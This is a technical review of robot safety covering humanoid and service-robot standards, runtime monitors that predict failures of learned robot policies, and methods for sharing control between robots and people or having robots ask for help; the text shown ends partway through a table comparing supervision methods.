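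Oitzman (2025), in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*, argues that companies cannot safely deploy humanoids alongside people until the new standards are complete. That is a little too strong, since a careful manufacturer could make a safe robot without them, but buyers would have no common test to identify it. Humanoids are also arriving well before the standards. China alone produced more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*.

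Robots in homes and public places come under a different standard, ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition, for personal care robots, tells designers to minimise instability but refers them to wheelchair tests, which do not cover a robot that balances by stepping. ISO's revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, reached the final draft stage in July 2025, according to a listing under the same title by DPS, the Albanian standards body. ISO had not published the revision by June 2026.

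In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues that the revision acknowledges hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions but provides no binding criteria or test methods for them. People change their behaviour around a home robot, and the robot responds to those changes, so testing the machine alone misses part of the danger. Lee adds that older adults, who are often the intended users, are poorly represented in the groups writing the standard.

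His complaint about missing tests is the most serious for a robot that might fall on a frail person. His objection that the standard has no enforcement mechanism is weaker, because ISO standards are voluntary and rely on regulators and customers to make companies follow them. ISO says the revision bases safety requirements on the conditions of physical contact between people and robots, so it does more than list hazards.

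In February 2026, China presented a national framework of standards for humanoid robots that includes safety and ethics, according to Kommersant's *В Китае разработали систему стандартов для человекоподобных роботов*. In August, the government published draft guidelines for developing the standards further, aiming for a coordinated system by 2028. The public comment period closed on 23 September, according to Itacanotizie.it's *La Cina studia “100 standard” da applicare alla produzione di robot umanoidi* (2026).

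On 2 December, China's industry ministry also said it would seek comments on a proposal for a mandatory ethics standard. Global Times reports that the standard would require robots to identify themselves as robots, obtain confirmation before intimate physical contact and avoid encouraging emotional dependence. None of the reported measures would reduce the danger of a fall.

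## Detecting when a learned robot policy is about to fail

Safety shields and separation rules can keep a robot arm from hitting someone, but they do not check whether the arm's learned policy is succeeding at its task. Since 2025, several research groups have built runtime monitors that score each attempt in progress and raise an alarm if it seems likely to fail.

Much of this work concerns vision-language-action models, because people want to give them instructions that their developers never tested. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models succeed in as many as 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks, but only 30–60% at new ones.

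### Why the policy gives no warning

A vision-language-action model usually plans movements in short sequences called action chunks. The robot carries out part of a chunk and takes new images, and then the policy plans again. Nothing in this loop checks whether the task is going well. The policy learns by imitating successful demonstrations, which contain few examples of someone recognising a hopeless attempt and stopping. In simulated tests by Gu and colleagues, policies missed an object and then made the placing movement with an empty gripper.

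Some policies, such as the open-source OpenVLA, build each movement from discrete tokens and assign every token a probability. These probabilities predicted failure poorly when Gu and colleagues tested them on a real arm. The four methods they tried scored between 46 and 59, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect monitor 100. Other policies, such as π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, produce movements by gradually refining random noise and do not supply a usable probability. Monitors for both kinds of policy therefore need other evidence that a failure is coming.

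### Five sources of evidence

**Unfamiliar observations.** *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor called FIPER that uses two small networks to measure how unfamiliar a scene is. One has fixed, random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its output on scenes from successful runs. Their outputs differ more in unfamiliar scenes, so FIPER uses the size of the difference as its score. A high score can be a false alarm, because a policy may work perfectly well in an unfamiliar scene, such as a table with a new tablecloth.

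**Disagreement among sampled actions.** Many policies are partly random, so a monitor can request a batch of plans for the same image and compare them. The overall spread of the plans is a poor guide to failure, because if a block is in the way, half may go left and half right, and both may work. FIPER instead measures entropy, which is low when the plans fall into a few tight groups and high when they scatter. An older method, STAC, checks whether consecutive batches of plans agree about the period they both cover. Sampling is slow, though. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.45 seconds per step for STAC with 256 samples, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the paper's own score.

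A failure detector can use the **policy's internal activations**, which are the numbers the network computes as it turns an image into a movement. The policy has to compute them anyway, so a small classifier can read them with little extra computation. SAFE uses this approach.

A second model can watch video of the robot for signs of failure. Robometer, a vision-language model with four billion parameters, estimates from video how far a task has progressed. Such a model can in principle recognise a semantic mistake, like picking up the wrong cup, but usually only once the mistake is visible. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured 550 milliseconds per judgement in *Progress Probes P²*. An arm moving at 1 m/s covers 55 centimetres in that time.

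The monitor can **predict the scene that would follow** from the movements the policy has just proposed, then score that scene. This is the newest of the five approaches and the only one designed to react before the robot makes the bad movement.

### SAFE from training to alarm

Gu and colleagues began SAFE by recording the last-layer activations of a policy called π0-FAST during ten simulated tasks and plotting them in two dimensions. Activations from failing runs clustered in one region, even across different tasks. When the robot dropped a pot halfway through one run, the activations moved into that region. This suggested that a single classifier might recognise failure in tasks it had not been trained on.

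For the real-robot tests, the researchers chose 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, stacking blocks and putting a knife on a plate. They collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each, 780 in all. They trained on runs from ten tasks and held back the other three, then repeated this with different random choices of tasks. Each run has one label, success or failure, so nobody has to mark when it went wrong.

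At each step, the simpler version of SAFE averages the last-layer activations into one list of numbers, and a two-layer network turns that list into a value *g* between 0 and 1. The score is the running total:

*score at step t = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₜ*

Training pushes the totals of failed runs up and those of successful runs down. Suppose the network outputs 0.1 per step while a run is going well, for a total of 2 after 20 steps. If the robot then drops the object and the output jumps to 0.9, the total reaches 11 by step 30, compared with 3 in a run that continues normally. A second version uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next and outputs the score directly. Either version typically trains in less than a minute and adds less than a millisecond per step.

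The researchers used ROC-AUC to measure how well the scores separate failures from successes. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher peak score than a randomly chosen successful one. On the real arm, the simpler version of SAFE scored 86.8 on its training tasks and 64.2 on the three held-back tasks. The best alternative, which compared each activation with stored ones from successful and failed runs, scored 80.4 and 60.3. Results on the held-back tasks varied by about 6 points depending on which tasks were randomly chosen, so SAFE's advantage there is small.

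Results in simulation were better, averaging 78 on unseen tasks. On the real robot, failures did not form a clear region in the plot. Gu and colleagues suspect this is because the real tasks were more varied and failed in more varied ways. If so, the shared "failure zone" may exist partly because the simulated tasks were similar.

One simulator used in the tests ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs are always the longest, and a detector that only counted steps would look perfect. To avoid this, the researchers compared all runs of a task over the same length of time.

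Gu and colleagues studied timing by having people watch videos of failed runs and mark when they would have stepped in. In one simulated benchmark, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The classifier may have predicted those particular failures, or it may have recognised tasks and starting positions in which this policy usually fails. Such an alarm is a good reason not to start, but it doesn't identify when a movement will become dangerous.

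### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Most of these monitors set their thresholds by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a set of past scores into a limit with a known false-alarm rate. Suppose engineers collect 49 successful runs, note the highest score in each, and sort the 49 peaks. For a false-alarm target of 10%, the threshold is the 45th smallest peak:

*(49 + 1) × 0.90 = 45*

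If the next successful run resembles the other 49, its peak score is equally likely to have any rank among the 50. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5 in 50, or 10%, chance of happening. This holds for any distribution of scores.

The 10% is an average over all the sets of 49 runs the engineers could have collected. For any one set, the true false-alarm rate will usually be between about 3% and 20%. Smaller sets also limit how low the target can go. With ten successful runs, even setting the threshold at the highest of the ten peaks leaves a one in 11 chance of a false alarm, so ten runs cannot guarantee a target below about 9%. Römer and colleagues used ten runs for each of their real-robot tasks and averaged their results over targets from 1% to 10%, which includes targets below that limit.

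The method limits false alarms but not missed failures. A monitor that ignored the robot and raised an alarm at random in 10% of runs would satisfy the same guarantee, but it would catch only 10% of failures. To guarantee a limit on missed failures, engineers would need a representative sample of failures, which is hard to collect when they could break the robot or hurt someone.

The guarantee also fails under distribution shift, because a run in new lighting or with a new object may not resemble the calibration runs. When Gu and colleagues calibrated SAFE on familiar tasks and tested it on unfamiliar ones, false alarms exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks.

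Many monitors let the threshold vary during a run, since a normal score may rise as the task proceeds. Engineers then have to set the whole threshold curve so that 90% of successful runs stay below it from start to finish. If they instead allowed 10% of successful runs to cross at each moment, more than 10% would trigger a false alarm at some point, because every run has many chances to cross.

### Doing without failed runs

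Xu and colleagues designed FAIL-Detect to train only on successful runs. They compared nine scores, and the best overall uses a model that transforms observations from those runs into something close to random noise with a standard bell-curve distribution. The score is a transformed observation's distance from the centre of the curve, so unfamiliar scenes score higher than familiar ones.

They tested these scores on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing would give 50%. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures slightly overstate the accuracy to expect in practice, because nobody knows beforehand which score will be best.

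For the changed scenes, the researchers crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it, or used a green towel when the policy had trained with white and grey ones. Most methods did worse in these scenes when their thresholds came from ordinary ones, and some flagged nearly every run. Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the changed scene helped, but engineers can do that only if they know about the change in advance. Xu and colleagues argue that some of the false alarms were reasonable, because the robot's successful runs were often slow and jerky.

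To avoid flagging harmless novelty, FIPER raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the sampled plans also differ widely. Across five test environments, including a real arm folding a rope into a pretzel and a mobile robot pushing a chair, this rule caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. When Römer and colleagues let either signal trigger the alarm, the monitor caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs.

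The 91% comes from a threshold set separately at each moment, which the conformal guarantee does not cover. With a threshold that the guarantee does cover, FIPER caught 72% of failures, with a false alarm rate of 16%. The false alarm rate was above the 1–10% targets, probably because the tests included altered scenes.

### Practising on changed scenes

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prepare SAFE for changes to the scene or the instruction. They add distracting objects such as a plush toy, change the background, or reword "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" as "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". They then rerun the policy and use the new runs to train the classifier and set its threshold.

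The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. On a real arm, SAFECAST raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54 with π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 with π0-FAST, averaged over a wide range of thresholds. But declaring every run a failure would have scored 0.73 with π0 and 0.77 with π0-FAST. That rule is useless in practice and scores well only because more than half the runs failed. SAFECAST clearly improves on SAFE in these scenes, but its π0 result is still poor.

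Simulating the changes also helped. A classifier trained entirely on simulated runs, with a threshold set from real ones, did better than one trained and calibrated on the smaller set of real runs. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore a formal guarantee and may fail under changes it was not trained on.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures that need no failed runs. The first is how far the policy's last-layer activations are from those in the training data, allowing for how much each normally varies. The second compares the unexecuted part of the robot's previous plan with the new plan for the same moments. If the two repeatedly conflict, for example because the old plan moves the gripper left and the new one moves it right, the policy is probably about to fail. This comparison needs only one plan per step, so it avoids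 the delay of sampling dozens.

The results depended heavily on the policy. On a task with cups, the combined monitor scored 0.93 out of 1 with one policy and 0.63 with another. The score combines how often alarms were correct with how many failures were caught, across all alarm thresholds. Test results for a monitor therefore apply to the particular policy and task tested, and engineers should repeat the tests when they update the policy.

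VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either signal crosses its threshold. This catches more kinds of failure, but if each signal has a false-alarm limit of 10%, the combined false-alarm rate can reach 20%. FIPER's stricter rule keeps the combined rate within 10% but misses more failures.

### Measuring progress

Bhardwaj and colleagues use a policy's activations to estimate how much of the task remains. They label each moment of a successful demonstration with the fraction of time left, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and fit a linear formula that predicts this fraction from the activations. The alarm score is the difference between the estimate and a normal schedule:

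*score = estimated fraction remaining − expected fraction remaining*

If successful runs average 20 seconds, half the task should remain after 10 seconds. An estimate that 0.8 of the task remains then gives a score of 0.3 and suggests that the robot is stuck. The formula needs no failed runs and takes about 0.03 milliseconds, roughly 20,000 times less time than Robometer.

The researchers compared several monitors on 600 simulated runs, half of which failed. They set each monitor's threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate and counted how many failures it had caught by each stage of the run.

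| Monitor | First quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, running total | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, recurrent | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, as supplied | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Robometer, retrained on these tasks | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

The best monitor missed nearly a quarter of the failures, and none detected more than 37% of them by the halfway point. Some failures may not have begun by then, so an alarm after that point was not necessarily slow.

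On a real arm, the probe scored 0.87 when the robot stacked blocks but 0.26 when it poured coffee beans, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A spill can happen while the robot is on schedule, and it may change only a small part of the image. The scores are also unstable because each task had only 20 runs. The same probe scored 0.84 on coffee beans when it had trained on other tasks.

Bhardwaj and colleagues give the probe an overall real-robot score of 0.78, the highest of the methods they compared. However, its scores on the six tasks average 0.72, below the 0.76 average for the best FAIL-Detect score. The paper does not provide good evidence that the probe is the most accurate monitor, although the probe is the fastest one compared.

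### From recognising failure to predicting it

A gripper two centimetres to the left of a cup may look normal in a camera image. Whether the robot is about to fail depends on its next movement, which could correct the error or knock the cup over. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor that uses both the current scene and that movement.

ReAP first trains a detector that reduces the camera images to a compact description of the scene and gives it a risk between 0 and 1. For failed runs, the target risk rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, because early images usually look normal and nobody has labelled when the failure began. ReAP then trains a predictor that uses the current description and the robot's proposed movements to estimate a later description, ten steps ahead for most policies. The same detector scores this predicted description, and ReAP raises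 an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk crosses its threshold.

The predictor seems to use the movements. Its balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67% when Liu and colleagues replaced the movements with those from another run of the same task.

The researchers also measured lead time, the interval between an alarm and the start of the failure. The table shows results for two policies on the same ten simulated tasks, averaged over false-alarm targets from 5% to 25%. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the detection rates and balanced accuracies they report. A negative lead time means the average alarm came after the failure began.

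| Policy | Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average lead, as share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | ReAP | 81% | 27% | +8% |
| OpenVLA | SAFE, running total | 49% | 12% | −5% |
| OpenVLA | FIPER | 68% | 7% | −49% |
| OpenVLA | FAIL-Detect's best score | 30% | 24% | −7% |
| π0 | ReAP | 78% | 5% | +5% |
| π0 | SAFE, running total | 84% | 11% | −2% |
| π0 | FIPER | 85% | 12% | −18% |
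| π0 | FAIL-Detect's best score | 84% | 12% | −10% |
| π0 | STAC | 94% | 78% | +8% |

ReAP was the only monitor here that, on average, warned before failure with a tolerable number of false alarms. STAC warned early mainly because it flagged almost everything. Failed runs lasted 535 steps, so ReAP's average lead was about 43 steps with OpenVLA and 24 with π0. At 20 steps a second, those leads would be roughly 2.2 and 1.2 seconds.

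These leads are approximate because an AI model, Qwen3.5-9B, labelled the start of each failure from sampled images, and because the averages leave out failures that the monitor missed. Liu and colleagues also trained SAFE with their own gradually rising labels. With all-or-nothing labels, SAFE had a higher balanced accuracy on OpenVLA than ReAP (80% against 77%), but it raised most alarms close to the end of the run or not at all, so ReAP's advantage is more in early warning than in accuracy.

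About half the OpenVLA runs failed, but failures would be much rarer in a factory. In the earlier example of 1,000 robot jobs with 20 failures, ReAP's detection and false-alarm rates on OpenVLA would give 16 correct alarms and about 265 false ones, so about 6% of alarms would be real. With its rates on π0, about a quarter of alarms would be real.

Liu and colleagues tested a real two-armed robot 40 times on each of three tasks and applied every monitor to the same recordings. The table shows balanced accuracy.

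| Monitor | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking up cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 71% | 90% | 80% |
| SAFE, running total | 69% | 89% | 68% |
| FIPER | 51% | 76% | 80% |
| FAIL-Detect's best score | 65% | 89% | 63% |

Only ten of the plate-stacking runs failed, so catching one more failure would raise a monitor's balanced accuracy on that task by 5 percentage points. The differences of one or two points between ReAP and SAFE mean very little. ReAP's lead over SAFE on cubes is larger, but FIPER did as well as ReAP there.

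Liu and colleagues describe two other systems that use prediction. Foresight starts from a model trained on large amounts of video. ContactGuard predicts the scene just after the gripper closes and scores that prediction before contact. This timing is promising for safety because ContactGuard can cancel a bad grasp rather than report it afterward.

### Task failure and human injury

All these experiments judge a run mainly by whether the robot completed its task, which is a poor measure of safety. A robot can fail without endangering anyone, for example by dropping a sponge. It can also strike someone's elbow and still put a cup in the right place, in which case the run counts as a success and could enter the training or calibration data as an example of normal behaviour.

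In one of the towel-folding tests by Xu and colleagues, a person pulls the towel out of position while the robot is working. The researchers tested whether the robot would recover and whether the monitor would detect the failure if it did not. They scored the folding but did not measure how close the arm came to the person's hand or how hard it might have hit it. The test is therefore evidence that a monitor can detect some consequences of human interference, but not that it can protect the person who interferes.

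The amount of real-robot evidence is also modest for a safety claim.

| Monitor | Trains on failed runs | Real-robot tasks | Real-robot runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Yes | 13 | 780 for training and testing |
| FAIL-Detect | No | 2 | Tests of 50 runs |
| FIPER | No | 2 | 10 successful runs per task for training and calibration, plus tests |
| SAFECAST | Yes | Mostly pick-and-place | 148 per policy for training and calibration, plus tests |
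| VLA-FAIL | No | 6 | Roughly 80 test runs per policy |
| Progress probe | No | 6 | 120 test runs |
| ReAP | Yes | 3 | 120 test runs |

Even a monitor that caught all ten failures in ReAP's plate-stacking test could have a true miss rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Engineers would need to test it on about 300 dangerous movements without a miss to show that it missed fewer than 1% of them. They could stage the movements with an instrumented dummy and label each run by the force of contact, but a dummy would not reproduce everything that people do near a robot.

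A warning must also leave time to stop. The arm in the earlier separation example needed 0.55 seconds to react and brake from 1 m/s. If a policy issues 20 movements a second, ReAP's ten-step prediction covers the next 0.5 seconds. Producing the movements and the prediction takes about 0.08 seconds, which leaves about 0.42 seconds to avoid a collision predicted for the end of that period. That is too short for the arm to stop from 1 m/s, but it could be enough at 0.5 m/s, where the arm would need only 0.35 seconds. A person's safety depends on the shortest warning times and on the failures that trigger no alarm, so the average warning time is not enough to judge it.

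In the real-robot tests, Liu and colleagues recorded ReAP's alarms without letting them change the robot's movements. This made the comparison fair, since every monitor was tested on the same runs, but the tests don't show whether stopping at the alarm would have helped. For example, a robot that stops with a full cup tilted over a keyboard may still spill the drink.

These monitors could plausibly already be used to save time and to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. In simulation, the best of them catch roughly four out of five failures, and some do so early enough to be useful. But missing one failure in five is far too often for a monitor to be the main protection for someone within reach of the arm. That protection still has to come from limits on speed and force, and from a separate system that detects people whether or not the task is going well.

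## Robots that share control with a person or ask one for help

When a monitor predicts that a robot is about to fail, the robot often needs a person's help. Suppose a robot arm is placing a cup of tea for a wheelchair user, who can steer it with a joystick. The cup could go on the wheelchair's tray or a side table. The user and the arm can steer at the same time, the user can take over when the arm makes a mistake, or the arm can stop and ask where the cup should go.

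### Steering at the same time

The usual way to share control is to blend the two commands into one:

*u = (1 − a) × u_person + a × u_robot*

Here *u* is the velocity at which the arm moves, and *a* is the robot's share of control, from 0 (the joystick alone) to 1 (the robot alone). Many systems raise *a* as the software becomes more confident about the user's goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) illustrates one measure of confidence with two goals, subtracting the probability of the less likely goal from that of the likelier one. If the software gives the table 90% and the tray 10%, its confidence is 0.8.

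Now suppose the user wants the tray. They push the cup left at 5 cm/s, while the robot's command is 5 cm/s to the right.

| Robot's share, *a* | Calculation | What the cup does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 | Moves towards the tray at 3 cm/s |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 5 | Stops |
| 0.8 | 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 5 | Moves towards the table at 3 cm/s |

*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps the robot's share at 0.8 so that the user always has some control. In this example, the user's remaining share isn't enough to move the cup in the right direction. The software's confidence should fall as the user keeps resisting, but the cup may already have hit something. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2015) adds a rule that returns control to the user when the user's and robot's commands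 differ widely.

Software can also be confident in the wrong goal when the user's actual goal isn't one it considers. Suppose the user wants to put the cup on the windowsill, but the software considers only the table and the tray. The user's movements might have a likelihood of 2% if the table were the goal and 0.1% if it were the tray. Comparing the two gives the table a probability of 95%, although neither goal explains the movements well. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, propose setting the robot's share of control by how well the most likely goal explains the user's movements. Here the fit is poor, so the user would keep most of the control.

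Javdani and colleagues' method lets the robot help without choosing a goal when the same movement is useful for more than one. For example, if the tray and the table are both ahead of the arm, moving forward is useful for either.

### Better performance, less sense of control

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robot arm to objects with a joystick. They varied the robot's share of control from 0 to 1 and asked people whether they felt they were causing the movement. As the robot's share rose, the arm took shorter paths but people felt less in control.

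The shorter paths are unsurprising, because the researchers gave the software the correct goal and it always aimed straight at that goal. The loss of control is more interesting, because people felt it even though the robot was heading where they wanted to go. The shorter paths also don't show that the robot moved faster, since the joystick mostly determined its speed in this study.

Participants then used a dial to set the robot's share of control themselves. The average setting was at or near one half in 54% of trials, but this is weak evidence that people prefer equal control, because the dial started at one half and people did not move it in two-thirds of trials.

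Most participants were 30 or younger, and Collier and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to disabled users. They cite a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries. Those users found that full autonomy took much less effort, but at the end they were, on average, more satisfied with manual control. A person may therefore dislike using an assistive arm even if it places the cup efficiently.

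Shared steering in cars gives the person more information about a disagreement. A motor turns the same wheel that the driver is holding, so the driver feels the motor's force and a torque sensor measures the driver's. If the driver pushes left with 3 newton metres and the motor pushes right with 1, the wheel turns left as if the driver alone were pushing with 2. The driver feels the resistance immediately, whereas someone using an ordinary joystick has to notice the cup going the wrong way. Keeping the motor weak enough for the driver to overpower also avoids the problem with the 0.8 cap.

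Feeling the machine's force can also make a person's conflict with it worse. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) cites aviation research in which pilots who sensed that they had less authority over the aircraft responded more strongly, so the pilot and the control system worked against each other. A driver swerving around a cyclist could similarly overcorrect if lane-keeping software steered back towards the cyclist and then suddenly stopped steering.

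### When the person decides to step in

HG-DAgger gives the person complete control while they intervene. The person watches the arm, takes over if the cup is heading for the edge of the tray, moves it to safety and hands control back. The system adds these recovery movements to its training data, which teaches the policy what to do in situations caused by its own mistakes. Ordinary demonstrations rarely include such situations.

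Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. An expert took over by turning an auxiliary steering wheel and handed back control by pressing a button, while a safety driver monitored the car. The table shows how each trained policy then drove on its own for roughly a kilometre.

| Training method | Collisions | Times the car left the road |
|---|---|---|
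| Imitation of demonstrations only | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger, which switches randomly between person and policy | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

A kilometre without a failure is compatible with a true rate of up to three failures per kilometre, so this result is promising but preliminary, and Kelly and colleagues say much the same.

HG-DAgger needs a person to watch continuously, and people do this badly when the machine usually works. Kelly and colleagues consider it unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise and respond to danger. The user with the cup would also gain little free time if they had to watch the arm throughout.

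### When the robot decides to ask

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the robot request an intervention when a situation is novel or risky. It measures novelty by training several versions of the policy and checking how much their proposed movements differ. Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task. For example, the robot could ask for help because a mug has an unfamiliar shape, or because a familiar mug is close to the tray's edge.

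The person sets a budget for help requests, such as 1% of time steps, and the software picks thresholds to match. It hands control back to the robot only when the person's movements are close to what the robot's policy would do and the risk has fallen well below the level that triggers a request. This prevents control from switching back and forth rapidly.

Hoque and colleagues compared several methods on a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a ring and threads it over a peg. The training figures are averages for successful runs.

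| Method | Who starts an intervention | Success alone after training | Interventions per training run | Human actions per training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Nobody | 24% | None | None |
| LazyDAgger, an earlier method | Robot | 48% | 1.46 | 13 |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 57% | 1.49 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 73% | 0.88 | 44 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted people less often but kept them busy for longer. It therefore suits people for whom interruptions are the main burden. When people could also help after training, HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger both succeeded in all 20 test runs, with slightly more than one intervention per run.

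The researchers also had a real surgical robot route a cable around four pegs. Without help, the robot succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts after training with ThriftyDAgger and 10 of 15 with HG-DAgger. With help, it succeeded every time with either method, with an average of 0.4 interventions per attempt. A difference of two successes is too small to favor either method, but the robot's requests for help were apparently about as useful as interventions chosen by a person who watched throughout.

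ThriftyDAgger asks someone to take the controls. KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help*, asks a question when an instruction is ambiguous. It works in four steps:

1. A language model lists up to four possible actions, and the software adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a score.
3. The software discards options below a threshold, which it sets by conformal prediction from about 400 earlier examples.
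4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose the user says "put the cup next to me". The model might score the tray at 0.50, the side table at 0.38 and the floor at 0.02. With a threshold of 0.20, the tray and the side table would both remain as options, so the robot would ask which one the user meant.

| Test on a real robot | Success without asking | Success with KnowNo | How often it asked |
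|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food by a person's preferences | 38% | 74% | In 92% of trials, at 58% of steps |
| Fetching and disposing of things in an office kitchen | 51% | 76% | In 67% of tasks |

Asking made a large difference, but the robot asked in most tasks. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (2023) also reports high help rates for KnowNo: 81% at a target success rate of 90%, and 87% at a target of 95%. That comparison used a weak language model, and the paper proposes a rival method. Today's models would probably ask less about puzzles they can reason through, but they would still have to ask about the cup because the instruction doesn't contain the answer.

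KnowNo's statistical guarantee covers the robot's choice of action but not its movement. In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%. Ren and colleagues also assume that the person answers correctly. People sometimes answer wrongly, as a remote agent did when telling a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

### Learning from corrections on real robots

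Since 2025, researchers have used human corrections to improve much more capable robot policies. The person is often also there for safety. *ConRFT* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) had an operator step in if a learning robot collided with something, used too much force or got stuck.

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) combined corrections with reinforcement learning, in which the policy also learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. In each of two rounds, they collected 600 unaided attempts at assembling cardboard boxes and 360 with human interventions. After the second round, the robot completed about twice as many boxes an hour. The final policies succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on every task except folding varied laundry, and one made espresso for 13 hours straight.

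The T-shirt folding policy improved over two rounds without any corrections, so human intervention is not always necessary. Amin and colleagues call intervention "a disruptive event" and note that even experts' interventions vary in quality. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and rely on reinforcement learning to improve speed.

*BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses the disruption by blending the person's commands with the robot's during each correction. The robot's share falls when the person's movement differs from the policy's, when the scene is unfamiliar, or when the person pushes hard. Unlike in the cup example, the robot doesn't need to guess a goal. The policy then trains on the blended movements.

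After five rounds of corrections by two of the researchers, the robot worked alone on two household tasks, with 20 attempts at each:

| Task | HG-DAgger | BlenDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Scooping almonds into a bag | 15% | 50% |
| Putting a can in a cupboard and closing it | 40% | 70% |

Corrections from 14 novices helped less. On the almond task, training on their HG-DAgger corrections reduced the policy's success to zero, while training on their BlenDAgger corrections improved it. With blending, the novices finished tasks faster and spent less time intervening, and they reported no clear difference in workload. Unlike the study by Collier and colleagues, this one did not include questions about users' sense of control.

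Blending also delays the person's command. In a simulated coffee task, the arm typically took 0.20 seconds to follow an intervention closely when the robot's share of control varied, compared with 0.15 seconds with HG-DAgger and 1.15 seconds when the robot's share was fixed at half. An arm moving at 10 cm/s would travel about 11 cm in 1.15 seconds, so a varying share is much safer if the person is trying to prevent a collision.

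### Hazards of switching control

The most direct hazard is that the robot moves suddenly when a person takes over. Suppose a robotic hand is holding a cup, and a remote operator takes control while their own hand is open. If the robot immediately copies the operator's hand, it drops the cup.

*Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with two robotic hands, each with 21 joint movements. Operators took over while the robot was holding a drill or a bread clip, 30 times for each task and method. With direct switching, the robot often dropped the object or loosened its grip on the drill's trigger. The paper's alternative copies only the changes in the operator's hand since the takeover, so the robot's hand stays still if the operator's does. This reduced the jump in the hand's commands by 99.8% on the bread clip task and prevented nearly all the failures.

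The operator's hand then no longer matches the robot's, which takes time to get used to. After picking up a drill, operators pressed its trigger in 8 of 10 attempts with the new method and in all 10 with direct copying. The new method was clearly better for sorting small parts, with one failed grasp in ten trials compared with eight for direct copying.

Li and colleagues also used an hour of corrections to train each of several policies. These scored 19% higher on average than policies trained on an extra hour of ordinary demonstrations. Small adjustments made while the policy kept running were generally better training data than complete takeovers, perhaps because they kept the robot closer to situations it would reach by itself.

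Network delay creates a different problem, because the operator sees where the arm was a moment ago. With a delay of 0.25 seconds each way, half a second passes between an event and the arm's response, even if the operator reacts instantly. At 10 cm/s the cup moves 5 cm in that time, which could take it over the edge of the tray. An operator who sees no response may also push harder and then overshoot. Sending a goal such as "put it on the tray" is safer than steering remotely, provided the arm can handle the movement and stop by itself if the connection fails.

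People can also be unsure who is in control. When the software blends its commands with the user's, the user may not know which of them caused an odd movement. Collier and colleagues found that most people did not notice a change of 0.1 in the robot's share of control, though they often noticed larger changes. When control switches completely between the person and the robot, the danger is that neither is controlling the arm. If the user lets go of the joystick believing that the robot has resumed, the arm should hold still until one of them clearly has control.

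An operator who looks after several robots also has to step in to help one without knowing what it has been doing. Hoque and colleagues had ten people supervise three simulated robot arms. When the method had robots request help, participants played a card-matching game between requests, but with HG-DAgger they had no game and watched all three arms.

| Method | Interventions | Tasks completed by the three robots | Card pairs found |
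|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger, an earlier robot-triggered method | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
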